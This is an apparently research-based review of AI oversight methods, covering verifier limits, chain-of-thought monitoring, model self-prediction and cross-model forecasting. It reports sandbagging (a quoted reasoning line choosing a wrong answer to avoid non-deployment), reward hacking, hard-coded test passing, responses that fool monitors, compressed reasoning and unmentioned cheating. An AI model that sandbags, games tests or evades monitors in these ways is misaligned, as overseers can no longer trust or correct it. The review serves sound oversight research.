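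Even running a program proves only what it returned on the inputs tested. If the tests for is_prime use only the input 7, an agent can pass them by hard-coding that answer.

An imperfect verifier is less useful for choosing among an agent's attempts even when nobody is trying to fool it. Suppose an agent makes N attempts at a task and the verifier picks the one with the highest score. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* shows, in a simple statistical model, that if the verifier's scores have a correlation ρ with true quality, selection achieves a fraction ρ of the improvement that a perfect verifier would. In its simulation with ρ = 0.5 and 4,096 attempts, the fraction was 50.2%. Making more attempts doesn't raise this fraction. Training against a fixed reward model can be worse, because the score keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls.

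Checks on single actions also miss harm that builds up over several. The agent described earlier, which leaked customer data through a series of reasonable steps, would pass a check on each step. A monitor that tracked where the personal data went could catch the leak without predicting anything, but only if somebody had thought to write a rule for it.

Some actions look harmless because the reason for them is hidden. Guan and colleagues built a test in which a model's stored memories include details about the user, such as gender, and the user asks for recommendations on topics such as personal finance. A cautious investment plan for a woman is biased if the model would have suggested a bolder one to a man, but a monitor can't detect this by inspecting the plan, which looks ordinary.

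### Is checking easier than doing?

The case for checking often rests on the generation-verification gap, the observation that language models can be better at judging answers than at producing them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three versions of it. The computational gap concerns problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. The aesthetic gap is the ability to recognise good writing without matching it. The factual gap, which they measured, is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it.

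Researchers invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models learned to verify each fact before they could recall it, and for part of training, verification was well above chance while recall was close to zero. When training moved on to other material, recall collapsed but verification declined more slowly. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on real facts, including share prices and basketball scores. A monitor can therefore be useful on a question it could not have answered itself.

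In the same experiments, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to a factual question and trained the models on the new version. The models then gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. A monitor with this weakness would approve an agent's outdated claim.

On longer tasks, checking attempts may now be harder than producing a successful one. In Terminal-Bench V2, agents carry out tasks by typing commands. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a perfect checker, choosing among all the attempts by all the systems on the leaderboard, would find a success for 98.9% of the tasks. Ordinary language-model judges cannot match this, partly because they give coarse scores and often rate two complex solutions the same.

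In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 agent tasks, and had each model write a program to accept valid solutions and reject invalid ones. They ran the programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual but valid approaches and deliberate attempts to cheat. This test is closer to what a developer would want from automated checking. The score is the percentage of valid solutions accepted plus the percentage of invalid ones rejected, minus 100, so a program that accepts everything gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100.

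| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini (lowest) | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

The programs rejected bad work fairly reliably, but even GPT-6 Astra's failed to accept about a third of the good work. A monitor that did this would raise many false alarms. The high rejection rates also overstate how well the programs could identify bad work, because some programs rejected everything. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, such programs accounted for 88 to 96% of the false rejections.

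In one case, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker for a banking task about a customer's credit card. The model listed the operations that an honest solution could use, but left out a permitted, read-only query about past disputes. All nine valid solutions in the hidden set included that query, so the checker rejected them all. The model had never confirmed that its checker would accept a complete, correct solution.

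Writing a check can be harder than doing the task, even when judging one particular answer is easier, because the check has to allow for every valid solution while the agent needs to find only one. People also write faulty checks. Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of their initial 267 tasks because of faults in the original benchmarks' checkers. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

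### Reading the chain of thought

When a monitor can't tell enough from an agent's work, the agent's reasoning may provide the missing information. In one test in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a model learns that it will not be deployed if it has advanced cybersecurity knowledge, and then gets a question on that subject wrong. A monitor can't tell from the answer alone whether the mistake was deliberate, but in one run the model's reasoning ended with "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." A monitor that reads this can tell that the mistake was deliberate without rerunning the agent or knowing how it usually behaves.

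To measure how often reasoning gives a monitor what it needs, researchers have to know the right verdict in advance. Guan and colleagues get it from three kinds of evidence:

| Kind of evaluation | How the researchers know the right verdict | What the monitor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They run the task with and without some change, such as a hint, and compare the agent's behaviour | Evidence that the change influenced the agent |
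| Process | Experts list every known route to a correct answer, and the agent answers correctly | Evidence that the agent took one of those routes |
| Outcome property | The result itself shows what the agent did, as when it passes impossible tests | Evidence of the misbehaviour |

One example of a process question is to find the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from the distance it travels before it decays. The experts listed three ways to solve it, each using particular results from relativity. The monitor succeeds if it finds one of these solutions in the agent's reasoning.

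The full suite has 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Guan and colleagues score most of them by the product of true positive and true negative rates described in the first section, on which random guessing gives 0.25. They score the process evaluations by the true positive rate alone, because these have no reliable negative cases. An agent that gets the muon's speed wrong, for example, may have used the right method and made an arithmetic mistake.

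The monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking, did poorly when given only the agent's actions and final answers. It did far better with only the chain of thought, without the tool calls or final answer. It generally did best with access to everything. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor than shorter reasoning. The agent Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception, with relatively informative actions and the least informative reasoning of the models tested.

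More information sometimes made monitoring worse. While monitoring OpenAI's training runs, Guan and colleagues found a few cases in which text in the agent's final response fooled the monitor. The text seemed designed to fool a reward model, the program that scores answers during training.

The reasoning does not have to be complete for a monitor to follow it. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that does a long multiplication and never writes down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows basic arithmetic can still follow the reasoning, even if it knows nothing about the agent's habits.

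Reading the agent's reasoning worked badly where the misbehaviour took no thought. Monitors missed genuine cases in one group of tasks where essential tools or information were missing and the agent could misbehave just by claiming to have finished. In the other outcome-property evaluations, the only misses that Guan and colleagues could find seemed to be labelling errors. Sycophancy was also hard to detect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports very low monitorability on questions, based on real anecdotes, about whether someone had behaved badly.

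### More compute and more questions

A developer can improve a monitor's verdicts by letting it think for longer. When OpenAI had a range of models monitor GPT-5 Thinking, the more capable ones generally did better, and reasoning models improved when they reasoned more. One monitor, o4-mini, gained more from extra thinking when it could see the agent's chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers. OpenAI therefore considers reading the reasoning a more promising way for weak but trusted monitors to keep up with stronger agents.

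The gain may apply only to reading. When Yin and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high, the checkers it wrote scored 0.5 points higher in one software set-up and 1.3 points lower in another. The model used many more trial runs, but these did not correct its mistaken assumptions about what counts as a valid solution.

The monitor can also ask for more evidence. OpenAI tried asking the agent a follow-up question after it had answered, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", with its earlier reasoning still in its context. The monitor then read the agent's reasoning about the question. This improved detection, especially for agents that had originally reasoned little, and asking repeatedly improved it further. The agent's reply helped less than the reasoning behind it, so the agents were less open in their replies than in their private reasoning. OpenAI describes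 these results as preliminary. The method requires no extra computation until an overseer has a reason to look closer, and it can be used long after the run if the overseer has kept the transcript and the model.

A developer can choose an agent that is easier to monitor. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons at length can nearly match the capability of a larger one that reasons briefly, while its reasoning reveals more to a monitor. Choosing the smaller model requires more computing and slightly reduces capability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

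### What the scores can hide

Intervention evaluations can estimate how many of an agent's responses the intervention caused, but not which ones. In the sycophancy example from the previous section, about 9 of the agent's 14 approvals of the flawed proof probably happened because the user expressed confidence in it. Guan and colleagues therefore give the monitor a true positive rate of 100% if it flags at least 9 of the 14, and a proportionally lower rate if it flags fewer.

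*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this measures the best case. A monitor that flags 9 approvals may have found all 9 that the user's confidence caused, or only 4 of them if its flags include all 5 that would have happened anyway. Its true detection rate is therefore between 44% and 100%, but its official rate is 100%. In general, if the monitor flags a share T of the observed cases and the intervention must have caused at least a share R of them, the detection rate lies between (T + R − 1)/R and T/R, within the limits of 0 and 1. More runs do not narrow this range. It shrinks to a single value only when the behaviour never occurs without the intervention, because the intervention must then have caused every observed case. Guan and colleagues published equivalent bounds in October 2026.

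The range matters when developers want to know whether a change has helped. Fu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B to explain how hints and other additions to a prompt affected its answers. On one set of logic problems, the score based on the upper bound rose by 12.45 points and the score based on the lower bound fell by 6.22. Developers using only the official metric would have seen a clear improvement, although the model may not have improved.

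Random variation caused a further error, which Guan and colleagues found and corrected. Their original method kept every problem on which the intervention seemed to have any positive effect. An intervention that does nothing will seem to have a positive effect about half the time by chance, and the monitor was then marked down for failing to detect an influence that did not exist. The revised method uses 18 of the 30 runs in each condition to decide whether the effect is large enough to be credible, and scores the monitor only on the other 12. In the original paper, sandbagging became harder to detect late in one training run. This decline in detection disappeared under the revised method, because the model had largely stopped sandbagging and there was too little left to measure.

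The evaluations also make the monitor's job easier than it would be in practice. In the intervention tests, the researchers tell the monitor which hint or change to look for, but a real overseer often won't know that there was a hint. All the monitors were OpenAI models, so a shared way of writing may have raised the scores of OpenAI's agents. The agents were also mostly not trying to evade the monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) notes the same limitation in its own method, which uses a language model to rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer. Several frontier models scored highly, but the paper cautions that such ratings cannot replace tests against models that deliberately evade a monitor.

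### Is reasoning becoming less informative?

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, could make the model's reasoning harder to read. If shorter reasoning earns more reward, for example, the model has an incentive to compress it. Guan and colleagues looked for this effect in early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose at the start of both training runs and then stayed roughly level, apart from a noticeable dip midway through the Codex run. They concluded that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale OpenAI was using in 2025, but two runs are limited evidence about the much larger runs since then.

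When Guan and colleagues directly rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, the reasoning became much shorter and sometimes shrank to a filler word such as "Weasel". Their evaluations detected the change. A narrower reward for avoiding three topics, including reward hacking, reduced monitorability slightly, and in only one of the 13 evaluations, so a smaller set of evaluations could have missed the effect.

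The findings from 2026 are mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracked the same product of rates while models trained on tasks with checkable answers. According to Fu and colleagues, this line of work shows that monitorability can improve without anyone rewarding it, but that the result depends strongly on the training data. UK AISI, however, found that models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning.

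Models can also be trained to be easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), one method raised the share of target cases that a monitor detected on a set of programming problems from 1.4% to 37.4%. Gains elsewhere were much smaller. On a set of competition mathematics problems, where the reasoning already scored 3.63 out of 4, the score rose to 3.69. The programming result shows that a model's reasoning can be almost useless to a monitor and that training can make it more useful, although the monitor still missed most cases after training.

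A model rewarded for reasoning that satisfies a monitor may learn to explain itself, or it may just learn to write what passes the monitor. OpenAI's researchers say the company aims to avoid putting strong optimisation pressure directly on the chain of thought, which seems to rule out at least some training of this kind.

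## Whether models predict themselves better than other models can

For a developer who wants a monitor with a good model of the agent, a second copy of the agent is an obvious candidate. If a model has privileged access to itself, meaning it can use information about its own workings that an outside observer cannot, the copy might predict the agent better than any other model could. The self-prediction advantage is how much better the copy predicts the agent than another model does when both are given the same information. Researchers have measured advantages of up to 25 percentage points on some tasks and none on others.

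### Training two models on the same records

A correct self-prediction proves little on its own. A model that expects to answer "36" when asked for 9 × 4 needs no special knowledge, because almost any model would give that answer. The standard test therefore asks whether an equally well-informed outsider does worse. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed it for two models, A and B:

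1. Give A thousands of prompts and record a property of each answer, such as its second character or whether it is an even number.
2. Train A to state that property when it sees the prompt inside a hypothetical question, without writing the answer first.
3. This training slightly changes how A behaves, so record its behaviour again. Train B on the new records, with the same kinds of question and the same number of examples.
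4. Ask both models about prompts from datasets that neither has trained on, and compare their predictions with what A actually does.
5. Swap the roles of A and B.

The questions ask models for a property of their answer because a model asked for its whole answer could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and respond to the prompt. B can learn any pattern in A's records, so if A still predicts itself better, it is presumably using something the records leave out. Swapping the roles checks whether one model is just better at predicting everything.

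Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own or another model's behavior, using 30,000 examples from six datasets, and tested them on six other datasets. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time, a self-prediction advantage of 16.7 points for Llama. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o, an advantage of 12.8 points for GPT-4o. A shortage of training examples doesn't seem to explain the gap, because in a separate analysis GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the study, had an advantage of only 0.8 points.

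The trained models also got better at predicting how often they would give different answers, although their training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt and no probabilities. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfectly calibrated prediction of the second character would give "a" a probability of 70%. On one task of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour cut the average error in its predicted probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while training it on another model's behaviour cut the error only to 21.3.

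Binder and colleagues then took the version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it to imitate 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further training on questions about itself. This changed its behaviour on other prompts too. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

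### Where the advantage stops

Before training, the models did about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer to each type of question. GPT-4o, with 32.6% accuracy, was the only model to score above that baseline, and only slightly. A developer who asks an off-the-shelf model what it would do should not expect this kind of self-knowledge.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a trained model predicts its own behavior by simulating itself. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", the early layers of the network might compute the likely next word, "Fuji", and later layers might then pick out its second letter. The researchers did not look inside the models to confirm this. But a network can't compute a whole review while producing its first word, so self-simulation would explain why trained models could not beat the baseline when they had to predict the sentiment of a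 film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story or the length of a response.

The self-prediction advantage was also missing on the question closest to an overseer's concerns. Binder and colleagues trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would abandon its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", a form of sycophancy. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, both well above the 50% baseline.

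### Is a model only its own closest relative?

If Llama predicts its own behavior better than GPT-4o does, that does not prove that Llama has special access to itself, because similarity could also explain the advantage. A model may predict another model better the more the two have in common, and GPT-4o differs from Llama in its training data, design and typical behavior.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, built a test that takes resemblance into account. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, where one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. For each pair they measured two things:

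- The direct preference is log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), where P is the probability the model assigns to a sentence. It reflects how the model generates text.
- The stated preference comes from asking the model which sentence is better English, and comparing the probabilities of its two possible replies.

They then correlated each model's stated preferences with the direct preferences of every model, including itself. If models can introspect, a model's statements should be closer to its own probabilities than to those of a nearly identical model, such as one with the same design and training data but a different random starting point.

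A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of its near-twins or of other models in the same family. The match was significantly worse only for unrelated models, by 0.03. Even within a single model, the correlation between statements and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Most of the models judged grammar accurately by both methods, so misunderstanding the question cannot explain the result. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, had the same result, including on strings of random words where no choice was correct.

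This contradicts the main result of Binder and colleagues less directly than it might seem, because Song and colleagues did no training, and untrained models had shown hardly any self-knowledge in the earlier study either. But Song and colleagues' objection still holds, because Binder and colleagues never compared Llama with a nearly identical model.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts both sets of findings. On this reading, models predict themselves better than other models can because each has access to its own learned abstractions. A model that shares many of those abstractions would share much of the advantage. Lindsey adds that none of this requires a model to be aware of its own processing, and prefers to call the ability self-modelling, reserving "introspection" for access to internal states.

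*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a monitor can sometimes use a closely related model instead of the same model it oversees. The researchers took patterns of activation inside Llama-3.1-8B, such as one that appears when the text mentions cities, and trained several models to describe what each pattern responds to. A language model graded the descriptions out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on its own patterns, but its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and its chat-trained variant 77.1. Qwen3-8B, from a different company, scored 70.3.

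Llama-3.1-70B did worse than the small relatives, partly because it represents information in a different format. Li and colleagues had to add a layer that translates the small model's activations into the large one's. The large model scored 63.9 when that layer started from random values. Pre-training the layer to align the two models' activations raised the score to 74.1. Part of the apparent self-knowledge here therefore comes from not having to translate between formats.

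### Better explanations from the model itself

Another experiment by Li and colleagues avoids the translation problem because it uses only text. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions followed by a hint such as "Hint: A". They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer, and to what. An overseer might want counterfactual predictions like this. Qwen got the full prediction right 83.4% of the time, and Llama 58.1%. Before training, Qwen got only 8.9% right. It predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6% of cases, although Li and colleagues had chosen the questions so that about half would change.

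Li and colleagues also changed Qwen's activations directly. For example, while Qwen processed "Paris is the capital of", they might insert activations from "Rome is the capital of" and check whether the answer changed from France to Italy. After training, Qwen predicted the outcome exactly in 64.0% of cases and Llama in 54.1%. The description task included a close relative of the target model, but neither of these comparisons with Qwen did, so resemblance to the target could still explain the results.

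Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, looked for self-knowledge in the explanations that models give without special training. A model might read a description of a patient, decide that the patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would decide about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation reveals how the first model decides, the second guess should be better. They measure the improvement as a share of what was possible:

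gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell in all five families, most for GPT-5 models (from 35.9% to 31.7%) and least for Gemma 3 (from 35.0% to 33.2%). The differences held even when the outside explainer was the stronger model, but they were small. Explanations from other families still provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, which means that most of what the predictors learned was a sensible account of the case that other models could also write.

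Some of the remaining advantage may come from reasoning the model wrote before answering, which the outsider never saw. Gemma 3, the only family without such reasoning, had the smallest advantage, 1.7 points. A monitor that reads the agent's chain of thought would already have that information.

Between 5% and 15% of self-explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma about a self-driving car, GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved. A monitor that believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight.

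### Scoring a model against a dummy

Comparing self-predictions across models is hard because some models are easier to predict than others. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, deal with this by subtracting the score of a dummy predictor, a rule that knows how the model behaves overall but ignores the particular example. For a yes-or-no question, it always gives the more common answer:

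skill = score of the model's predictions − score of the dummy predictor

Suppose prompt edits change one model's answer in 5% of cases. The dummy predicts "no change" every time and scores 0.95. If the model scores 0.96 when predicting itself, its skill is the difference, 0.01. A second model changes its answer in half of all cases, so its dummy scores 0.50. If that model scores 0.70 when predicting itself, its skill is 0.20. The first model's raw accuracy is much higher, but its predictions contain almost no information about which edits change its answer.

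For numerical predictions, Zeng and colleagues use the score 1 − (prediction − true rate)², and the dummy always predicts the average rate. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its solution to a programming problem would call one of a list of built-in functions. One of five solutions did, a rate of 0.20, so the prediction scored 1 − 0.72², or about 0.48. If the average rate across problems were 0.40, the dummy would score 1 − 0.20² = 0.96 on this problem, and the model's skill would be −0.48.

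When the behaviour is rare, subtraction gives even a perfect predictor a low score, which for the first model above would be only 0.05. The formula that Mayne and colleagues use divides the skill by its maximum possible value, which would give the first model 0.01/0.05, or 20%, and the second 0.20/0.50, or 40%. But dividing by a small number magnifies the effect of chance, so one more correct guess in every hundred would double the first model's score to 40%. Either score needs many examples to be reliable when the behaviour is rare.

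Models in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark showed real but limited skill at prediction, and some strong models failed in surprising ways. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a school-level arithmetic problem. Adding a short misleading statement changed the answer to 622 in nine of ten runs for GPT-5.5 and all ten for Gemini. When asked in advance, both models predicted that the statement would make no difference.

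A positive skill score shows that a model's predictions carry information about its behaviour. Testing for privileged access also requires scoring an outsider's predictions of that model. In the sycophancy test by Binder and colleagues, Llama's skill score for predicting itself was 24.5 points, while GPT-4o's for predicting Llama was 26.5.

Zeng and colleagues made the same comparison after using reinforcement learning to improve models' self-predictions. The models estimated how often a given edit would flip an answer. Qwen, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. However, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each had an advantage in predicting itself. Zeng and colleagues conclude that success depends at least as much on the predictor's general capability as on whether it is predicting itself.

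### Clues in the input

A model can also seem to report on its internal state when it is only reading the prompt. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which researchers asked a model to predict labels derived from its activations. Earlier researchers had taken correct predictions as a sign of introspection. In one experiment, the labels described the strength of competing beliefs when a text contradicted something the model knew, such as by placing Paris in the wrong country.

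Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the same labels from the names alone, without the conflicting text. The classifiers used the fixed numerical codes that a model assigns to words before processing them. On the labels for the known fact, the classifiers scored 50% for Llama 3 70B and 57% for Gemma 3 27B, while the models scored 46% and 48% when predicting themselves. An observer with no access to the model's internal state could therefore do the task at least as well.

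Singh and colleagues also questioned an experiment in which Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capitals, to a model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the activations alone and instead prompted the model to be obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had seemed to pass the original test, often reported this as an injected thought too. They failed to distinguish the prompt from an injection even when they could choose between the two explanations, so they may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

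The comparison between self-trained and cross-trained models still stands. Singh and colleagues accept that if a model simulates its own response, as Binder and colleagues propose, it has privileged access. They deny that this simulation amounts to a model monitoring its own states, but an overseer who only wants accurate predictions does not need the model to monitor itself.

### One answer and a general tendency

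An overseer usually wants to know about an agent's tendencies, such as how often it gives in to pressure and in which situations, rather than details like the second letter of its next answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models know their own tendencies, using 12 models or model settings and nine evaluations, including sycophancy, reward hacking and misbehaviour by agents.

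In the sycophancy evaluation, they measured how often each model dropped a correct answer under pushback, separately for each subject in a large multiple-choice exam. They then asked the model to predict those rates. The score is the correlation r between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if the predictions follow the differences between subjects perfectly and 0 if they carry no information about them. They averaged this over all the models and evaluations:

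| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the same questions but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

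Asking about AI agents in general worked as well as asking about the model itself: the gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. When Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour, the answers fitted the model's own behaviour (0.27) only slightly better than other models' behaviour (0.25). The models seem to answer questions about themselves by applying a rough theory of how AI assistants behave.

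This result would be unsurprising if all models behaved alike, because no model would then have an advantage in predicting itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the measurable variation in each model's behaviour could not be explained by the behaviour of the other models. The share was only about 4% for the evaluation of which exam subjects a model finds hard, but up to 97% for the evaluations of whether agents follow policy. The models showed no self-prediction advantage even on the agent evaluations, though these were harder to predict because the models were shown only the opening of each task.

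Models did give different estimates when asked about themselves. When given only a description, they put their own rate of harmful behaviours 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. An overseer who has to rely on asking may do better to leave the model's name out of the question.

When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better only at the kind of prediction they had practised. The training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it, and another round of training would change the behaviour again. They suggest that tendencies are harder to learn than single answers because the network computes a single answer as it processes the prompt, so training can teach it to report a property of that answer. The network does not compute a rate across hundreds of situations at any one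 moment.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in their designs. The advantages in the last column are on different scales, so only their direction and rough size are comparable.

| Study | What the model had to know | Trained for the task? | Outside comparison | Advantage from being the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of a short answer | Yes | Another family | 13 to 17 points for GPT-4o and Llama |
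| Binder and colleagues | Whether pushback changes an answer | Yes | A stronger model | None |
| Li and colleagues | The effect of removing a hint | Yes | Another family, similar size | 25 points |
| Zeng and colleagues | How often an edit flips an answer | Yes | Other families | Depends on the pair |
| Mayne and colleagues | Its reasons for a decision | No | Other families | 1.7 to 4.3 points |
| Song and colleagues | Its preference between two texts | No | Near-twins and others | None |
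| Blandfort and Pawar | Its rates of behaviour across situations | Mostly no | Other models | 0.02 in correlation |

Only models trained to predict their own behaviour did so much better than other models could. Untrained models had a small advantage or none. Even training gave no advantage where the other model could work out the answer by other means, as GPT-4o apparently did with Llama's sycophancy.

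How well an outsider can predict a model by reasoning depends on the task. A capable model can judge whether a misleading sentence is likely to confuse a weaker one, and may judge this better than the weaker model can. It is much less likely to work out which animal Llama will name next in a list, because nothing in the prompt determines the choice. Self-prediction should therefore have the largest advantage when models behave differently from one another and the network can compute the behaviour in one pass. Predicting the second letter of a model's answer meets both conditions, whereas predicting an agent's tendency to break policy across many situations meets only the first. This conjecture fits most of the results, but the two studies of hints and pushback remain hard to reconcile. The outsider's capability may explain part of the difference, since Binder and colleagues used a stronger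 model and Li and colleagues used one of similar size.

The choice of baseline also affects what a positive result means. Beating a dummy predictor shows that the predictions depend on the particular case. Beating a model from another family shows that the target, or a model like it, has an advantage in predicting the target. Only a comparison with a very similar model that had the same training can show whether that advantage comes from the target's access to itself or from similarity alone, and the studies with the largest advantages on behaviour did not include one. Until someone runs that comparison, a developer has no strong reason to think that a copy of the agent would predict it better than a very similar model would.

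Attempts to use self-knowledge for oversight have also had mixed results. The CHIVE study found no evidence of privileged access, while Transluce's observer, which shares the agent's weights, beat external models trained on the same data. The observer judges completed runs, which is easier than self-prediction because it does not have to simulate anything.

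## How well one model can forecast another

Most monitors are a different model from the agent they watch, often a smaller, cheaper or older one, so they don't have the advantage of predicting themselves. They may still forecast the agent fairly well, since language models learn from much the same text. Their accuracy depends on whether they are forecasting the agent's next word, a decision, a mistake, or harm that is several steps away.

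### The next word

Developers measure how well a small model forecasts a large one whenever they use speculative decoding, a method of speeding up the large model. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a large model normally runs once per token. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one run.

Suppose the small model gives token x probability q(x) and the large model gives it p(x). The system keeps a drafted token with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p(x) exceeds q(x), in proportion to p(x) − q(x). The resulting text has exactly the same distribution as text sampled from the large model alone.

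The expected acceptance rate is Σ min(p(x), q(x)), which equals 1 − ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|. The subtracted term is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For example, suppose the is_prime agent has written "I will now" and can continue in three ways:

| Next token | Large model, p | Small model, q | Chance of keeping it if drafted | Contribution to acceptance |
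|---|---|---|---|---|
| edit | 0.6 | 0.3 | 100% | 0.3 |
| report | 0.3 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.3 |
| skip | 0.1 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.1 |

The acceptance rate is 0.7 and the total variation distance is ½(0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.3. The system rejects 30% of drafts and always replaces them with "edit", the only token to which the small model gave a lower probability than the large model did. These replacements raise the total probability of "edit" to the large model's 0.6.

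The acceptance rate doesn't penalise a forecaster for the agent's randomness, whereas a count of matching words does. A small model with exactly the right probabilities would have an acceptance rate of 1, even though two independent samples from the large model would match only 46% of the time here.

An agent's decisions can be hard to predict even when the acceptance rate is high, because only a few tokens determine them. In a 200-token message, a single token might determine whether the agent edits the test or reports the fault. If the acceptance rate is 0.95 on the routine tokens and 0.2 on the decisive one, the average is 0.946, and a perfect forecast of the decisive token would raise it only to 0.950. The small model also sees everything the agent has written so far, so it can easily predict "the test file" once the agent has written "edit". The acceptance rate can also understate how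 well the small model predicts decisions, because two models that would both report the fault may word the report differently.

### An answer

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, avoid the problem of wording by looking only at the tokens that carry the answer. They compared eleven models from four families: Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini. In their main test, a model reads a passage and answers a question about it with "true" or "false". Its log-odds are

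ℓ(x) = log P(true | x) − log P(false | x),

which is positive if the model leans towards "true" and moves further from zero as the model becomes more confident. Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds over 3,270 questions. A fidelity of 0.85 means that a straight-line rule based on one model's log-odds accounts for 85% of the variation in the other's.

Two models can have high fidelity and still give different answers. If one model's log-odds were always 2 higher than the other's, their fidelity would be a perfect 1, but they would still give different answers whenever the lower of the two log-odds fell between −2 and 0. A forecaster could correct for this after seeing enough of the agent's answers to learn the offset.

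| Pair of models | Same family? | Prediction fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B | Yes | 0.956 |
| Llama 3.3-70B and GPT-4o | No | 0.852 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Yes | 0.838 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B and Qwen 2.5-14B | Yes | 0.795 |
| Median of all pairs | | 0.718 |

Llama 3.3-70B forecasts GPT-4o slightly better than GPT-4.1 does. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5-0.5B, had low fidelity to every other model, including the larger Qwens. Picking a monitor from the agent's own model family therefore doesn't guarantee good forecasts.

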